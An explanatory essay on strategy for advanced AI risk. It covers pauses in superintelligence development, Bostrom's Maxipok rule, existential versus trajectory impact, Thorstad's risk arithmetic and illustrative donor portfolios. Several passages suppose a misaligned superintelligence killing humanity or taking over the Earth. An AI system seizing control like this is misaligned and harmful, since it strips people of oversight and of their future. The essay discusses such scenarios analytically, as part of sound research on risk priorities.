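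A pause could make the next advance more dangerous. Suppose it stops large training runs for four years, but better chips and algorithms double the effective computing power of the largest possible run each year. Developers could then train a system with 16 times as much when the pause ends, and society would have had no chance to adapt to the systems in between. Yudkowsky and Soares would try to prevent this by also restricting computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. But a treaty that covers more needs more surveillance, and Bostrom fears that the enforcement system could become totalitarian.

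The chance of success needed to justify a pause depends on whose interests count. Suppose the risk from launching superintelligence today is 30 percent. A successful two-year pause would cut it by ten percentage points, and a botched one would raise it by five. For people now alive, two years of ordinary deaths are as bad as about 3.5 points of added risk, so the pause is worthwhile only if it has at least a 57 percent chance of working. For someone whose concern is humanity's survival and who puts the background risk at 0.1 percent a year, a 34 percent chance is enough.

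Bostrom's support for a pause also depends on its type. He most favours one in which a leading developer uses up its own lead, since this requires no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but carries a greater risk of bureaucracy and military control. A worldwide ban leaves fewer places for dangerous work to continue, but for the same reason it could more easily become permanent. If the leading projects in the United States and China were level, he thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

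A temporary pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps waiting another minute. The officials in charge might usually be healthy and not very old, so each new group could have its own reasons to delay.

How bad a permanent pause would be depends on the value of a world without superintelligence. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of ruin from 40 to 20 percent but has a 30 percent chance of becoming permanent. If success is worth 100 and ruin 0, launching now is worth 60. The pause is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56, plus 0.3 times the value of a world without superintelligence. Someone who thinks that world would eventually end up worth 0 should launch now. Someone who thinks it would last and be worth 50 should choose the pause, which is then worth 71.

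## What should be worked on, and when, if the middle matters?

Only a few companies and governments can launch or pause superintelligence, but many people decide where to donate or what work to do. People who expect either ruin or a superb future will mostly try to prevent ruin, but those who think a middling world could last also have reason to improve it.

### Maxipok

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* put safety ahead of speed. A decade later, his *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) turned this priority into a practical rule called Maxipok. Under this rule, people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

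MacAskill and Assadi show that Maxipok follows from Dichotomy if people can also change the probability of catastrophe by a meaningful amount, and if differences in value within each cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters. Suppose all good futures are worth between 99 and 100, and all bad ones between 0 and 1. Improving a good future can then add at most one point, while moving two percentage points of probability from bad futures to good ones adds about two.

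To compare projects more generally, they split the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript *b* marks their values if a person wastes her time or money, and *x* marks their values if she takes action *x*. If catastrophe is worth 0, the action adds

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

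The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if catastrophe is avoided. For example, suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and futures without a catastrophe are worth 50 on average. A project that raises the chance to 81 percent has an existential impact of 0.5. A project that raises the average to 51 has a trajectory impact of 0.8. Someone who accepts Dichotomy believes that nothing can noticeably change the value of a good future, and so thinks the second project is impossible.

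If Dichotomy is false, improving the future's trajectory may be able to add much more value than reducing the risk to survival. MacAskill roughly expects an 80 percent chance of survival and, if we survive, a future that achieves 10 percent of its potential. Eliminating all the risk would then multiply the future's expected value by 1.25, while making the future as good as possible if we survive would multiply it by ten. But these figures don't show that anyone knows how to achieve even a hundredth of that improvement.

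### Strong World Government

Following Maxipok can also lead to a harmful choice. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent less valuable at every later time.

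Suppose that without this government, the future is worth 100 if humanity survives and has an expected value of 99. With the government, survival is certain, but the future is worth only 95. The government's existential impact is then +1, its trajectory impact is −5, and its total impact is −4. Maxipok still favours the government, because only existential impact counts under that principle.

The government would be worth having if it removed a risk of more than 5 percent, or if it made the future less than 1 percent worse. It might also be worth having if it were meant to dissolve after ending the danger, even if it might refuse to. Ignoring the harm it did in the meantime, it would be worth having if the chance of its becoming permanent were below 20 percent, since a 20 percent chance of a 5 percent loss is an expected loss of 1 percent. So even when safety requires concentrated power,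 whether that power is worth accepting can depend on the terms on which it ends.

### A rule of thumb

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Maxipok is a heuristic, so it can't be true or false and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other heuristics. Bostrom's wording supports this reading, since he calls Maxipok a "rule of thumb" in a passage that Beckstead quotes. One counterexample doesn't refute a rule of thumb, and proving that better actions exist doesn't help people find them.

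The same reader suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent mistakes would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. Such mistakes would be existential catastrophes, so anyone following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. This is a good defence of Maxipok as everyday advice, but it leaves out permanent losses of 5 or 20 percent, which are the losses people might accept in exchange for safety.

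Maxipok also has a political advantage, because the United States, China and Russia could agree not to destroy the world without agreeing on what kind of future they want.

Even someone who thinks the future is roughly all-or-nothing may want a second goal besides avoiding catastrophe. *Beyond Maxipok*, a LessWrong post, starts from the idea that a great future requires a long series of good decisions, which nobody is likely to make by luck. Such a future would almost certainly depend on a decision-making process that kept getting them right. The post calls this "good reflective governance" and recommends making it more likely while also working to avoid catastrophe. But it warns against committing to a particular version now, because nobody knows all the ingredients, and a thoughtful dictatorship that left one out might never discover its mistake.

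### The Existential Choices debate

The EA Forum held its *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025 to discuss whether extra work does more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving the futures in which "we" survive.

The definition of "we" covered all intelligent life originating on Earth, so an AI that killed every human and built its own civilisation would not count as extinction. Most alignment work therefore counted as improving the future. One voter in the *Discussion Thread* ignored the definition because it seemed too far from the ordinary meaning.

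Estimates of the risk also varied widely. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), the forum user finm put extinction in this sense at much less than 1 percent this century. MacAskill gave 1 to 5 percent to an event that would make it inevitable, such as a disaster that killed humanity and left no species able to develop technology again. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put the chance that a misaligned superintelligence destroys the biosphere at about 90 percent without a global moratorium. Colbourn doubted that such an AI would count as life or matter morally, so some of this gap came from differing definitions.

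MacAskill argued for improving the future mainly because so few people are trying to. US agencies value small reductions in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that killed all of them. MacAskill didn't expect them to spend that much, but took the figure as a sign of hidden demand that would emerge as the danger became clearer. Hardly anyone has a similar wish to see distant galaxies put to their best use. Christopher Clay, a forum user, replied that the $10 million figure reflects a government's wish to avoid blame more than public sentiment. Tremlett added that officials designed it for much smaller trade-offs. These are good reasons not to use it to predict spending on extinction, but MacAskill's contrast between wanting to survive and caring about distant galaxies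 doesn't depend on it.

Many voters agreed that improving the future was important but doubted that anyone could do it. MacAskill answered that he had been equally sceptical a decade earlier about work on AI takeover, when there were almost no organisations to fund or join. Research and new organisations changed that. His example is a reason to fund exploratory work, but it is a single success, and people tend to forget the fields that never became useful.

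The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised a deeper problem. Extinction lasts forever, but later events could undo a change in values or institutions. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if only extinction had lasting effects, the sensible rule would be to keep *some* civilisation descended from humanity alive. An AI civilisation would qualify, so there would be little reason to work on alignment, which would be an awkward result for most advocates of Maxipok.

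Another objection was that the debate had little practical use. A forum user called jackva argued that few projects predictably make survival more likely without also improving the future that follows, or the reverse. Preventing a war between nuclear powers, for example, makes survival more likely and probably leaves better institutions behind. Jackva also argued that weighing extinction against other losses in public could alienate potential allies.

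### Thorstad's challenge

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether preventing catastrophe is as valuable as Maxipok's supporters assume. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that high existential risk can make preventing a catastrophe less valuable, because humanity may survive one danger only to die of the next. People who think the risk is high usually draw the opposite conclusion, that reducing it should be an overwhelming priority.

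In the simplest version, every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20 percent, the future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1 percent, it is worth 999. Now suppose someone removes all of this century's risk but can't affect later ones. The expected value becomes v/r, and the gain is

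v/r − v(1 − r)/r = v.

Eliminating this century's risk is worth exactly one century, however high the risk is. A higher risk makes humanity more likely to need saving but also shortens the future it can expect, and the two effects cancel out. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century.

The gain is much larger if humanity is passing through a brief "time of perils". The next table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. The risk is 20 percent per century during the dangerous period and lower afterwards.

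| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

(One sentence in the paper gives 160 centuries, but the table and the formula give 16.) Thorstad compares two people who face a 20 percent chance of dying each day. One has to get through a weekend and should try hard to survive. The other has to get through a year and will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

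Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, growing wealth or settlements in space will end the danger soon. A few colonists on Mars, for instance, would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. But in a footnote Thorstad sets aside the possibility that matters most here, that AI itself might end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage every risk. On the all-or-nothing view, something like this usually happens. If it happened within this century and left a risk of 0.1 percent per century, cutting today's risk by a tenth would be worth about 20 centuries.

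Thorstad therefore shows that the largest estimates depend on what happens after the transition, but doesn't refute the case for preventing an AI catastrophe. The safest arrangement may also do the most harm to the future's value. A single entity strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would resemble the strong world government and could make every later century worse.

High continuing risk also reduces the value of improving the future. A permanent 1 percent improvement is worth about ten centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent per century, but only about four years if the risk is 20 percent. Someone who expects the risk to stay high has more reason to help people alive now.

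Work on one danger is also worth more when the others are small. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) re-examines a proposal to spend $250 billion on biosecurity to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent in every century. One version of the original estimate was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. That figure holds if the total risk from all causes is 1 percent per century, but if the total risk is 20 percent, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health charities. Success with AI could therefore make biosecurity hundreds of times more cost-effective by lowering the total risk.

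### When to spend

On the all-or-nothing view, a donor should usually spend everything before the decisive transition. Any money she saves will be useless if humanity dies out and will hardly matter if the future is superb. A donor who expects an outcome between these extremes has a reason to keep a reserve, even if she expects superintelligence just as soon.

Suppose savings double in ten years, and a dollar will do as much good then as now if there is still something left to influence. Two donors think there is an 80 percent chance that superintelligence arrives within those ten years. The first thinks its arrival will settle everything, so a saved dollar is worth 2 × 0.2, or 40 cents. The second thinks there will still be something to influence in half of the futures where it arrives, so a saved dollar is worth 2 × (0.2 + 0.4), or $1.20.

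A reserve is a poor way to influence decisions that may soon become permanent. *Against Maxipok* lists several such decisions, including the legal status of digital beings, the design of the first global institutions and the division of resources in space. Early work on these questions costs little because it is mostly research and drafting, and because few people's fortunes yet depend on the answers. Tyler John, a grantmaker who took part in the symposium Tremlett organised, describes many attempts to shape the long-term future as power grabs by people with particular values. John thinks such attempts will meet less opposition if they don't shift any power until later, because people who seek power mostly want it soon.

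Early decisions are also more likely to be wrong, which is a reason to make them reversible. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on acquiring resources in space, and treaties that lapse unless countries renew them. Suppose a good rule is worth 10, a bad one −10 and a lapsed one 0, and that countries would renew 90 percent of good rules and 40 percent of bad ones. If a rule has a 70 percent chance of being good, it is worth 4 on average if permanent and 5.1 if renewable. Making it permanent is better only if that chance is above about 86 percent, and few people could claim to be that sure about a rule on the rights of digital minds.

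*Beyond Maxipok* gives similar advice for the longer term. People can rarely make detailed plans more than 20 years ahead, but they can encourage habits, such as honesty and cooperation, that would help later generations decide well. A follow-up, *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, gives higher priority to AI systems that help people become wiser, cooperate and reflect.

### Two portfolios

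Imagine two donors with $100 million each. They agree about the chance of ruin, but the first expects any other future to be superb, while the second thinks a middling world could last. With invented figures, they might divide their money like this:

| Project | First donor | Second donor |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and monitoring of AI systems | $50m | $25m |
| Agreements to pace AI, and ways to verify them | $30m | $15m |
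| Biosecurity | $10m | $10m |
| Preventing anyone from using AI to seize power | $10m | $15m |
| Temporary rules for digital beings and space | – | $10m |
| Tools for moral reflection and bargaining | – | $5m |
| Help for displaced workers and recovery from AI disasters | – | $10m |
| Reserve for after superintelligence arrives | – | $10m |

The first four projects appear in both portfolios. The first donor funds work to prevent seizures of power because a permanent dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe. The second also worries about milder concentrations of power that would leave the future a tenth worse. Both want to pace AI development, the first to gain time for alignment research and the second partly so that courts, schools and legislatures can adapt.

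The second donor's other projects make sense only if humanity survives and its future is still undecided. One contributor to the EA Forum debate wanted an AI "bargain solver" to find the agreement that gives each group as much as possible of what it wants. It would be valuable if many groups shared power, but nearly useless if humanity were extinct or everyone already agreed. Help after a disaster matters more if disasters are usually survivable, as the LEAP experts' forecasts suggest.

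The donors would disagree most about projects that improve safety by concentrating power. Suppose governments could merge all frontier AI development into one closely guarded project, which would cut the risk of ruin from 20 to 15 percent. The first donor thinks this raises the future's expected value from 80 to 85. The second fears that whoever ran the project would keep too much power, making the futures that avoid ruin 10 percent worse. By her estimate, the expected value would fall to 0.85 × 90, or 76.5. She should support the merger only if she can get that loss below about 6 percent, for example by helping to pay for independent inspectors and a binding date for breaking the project up.
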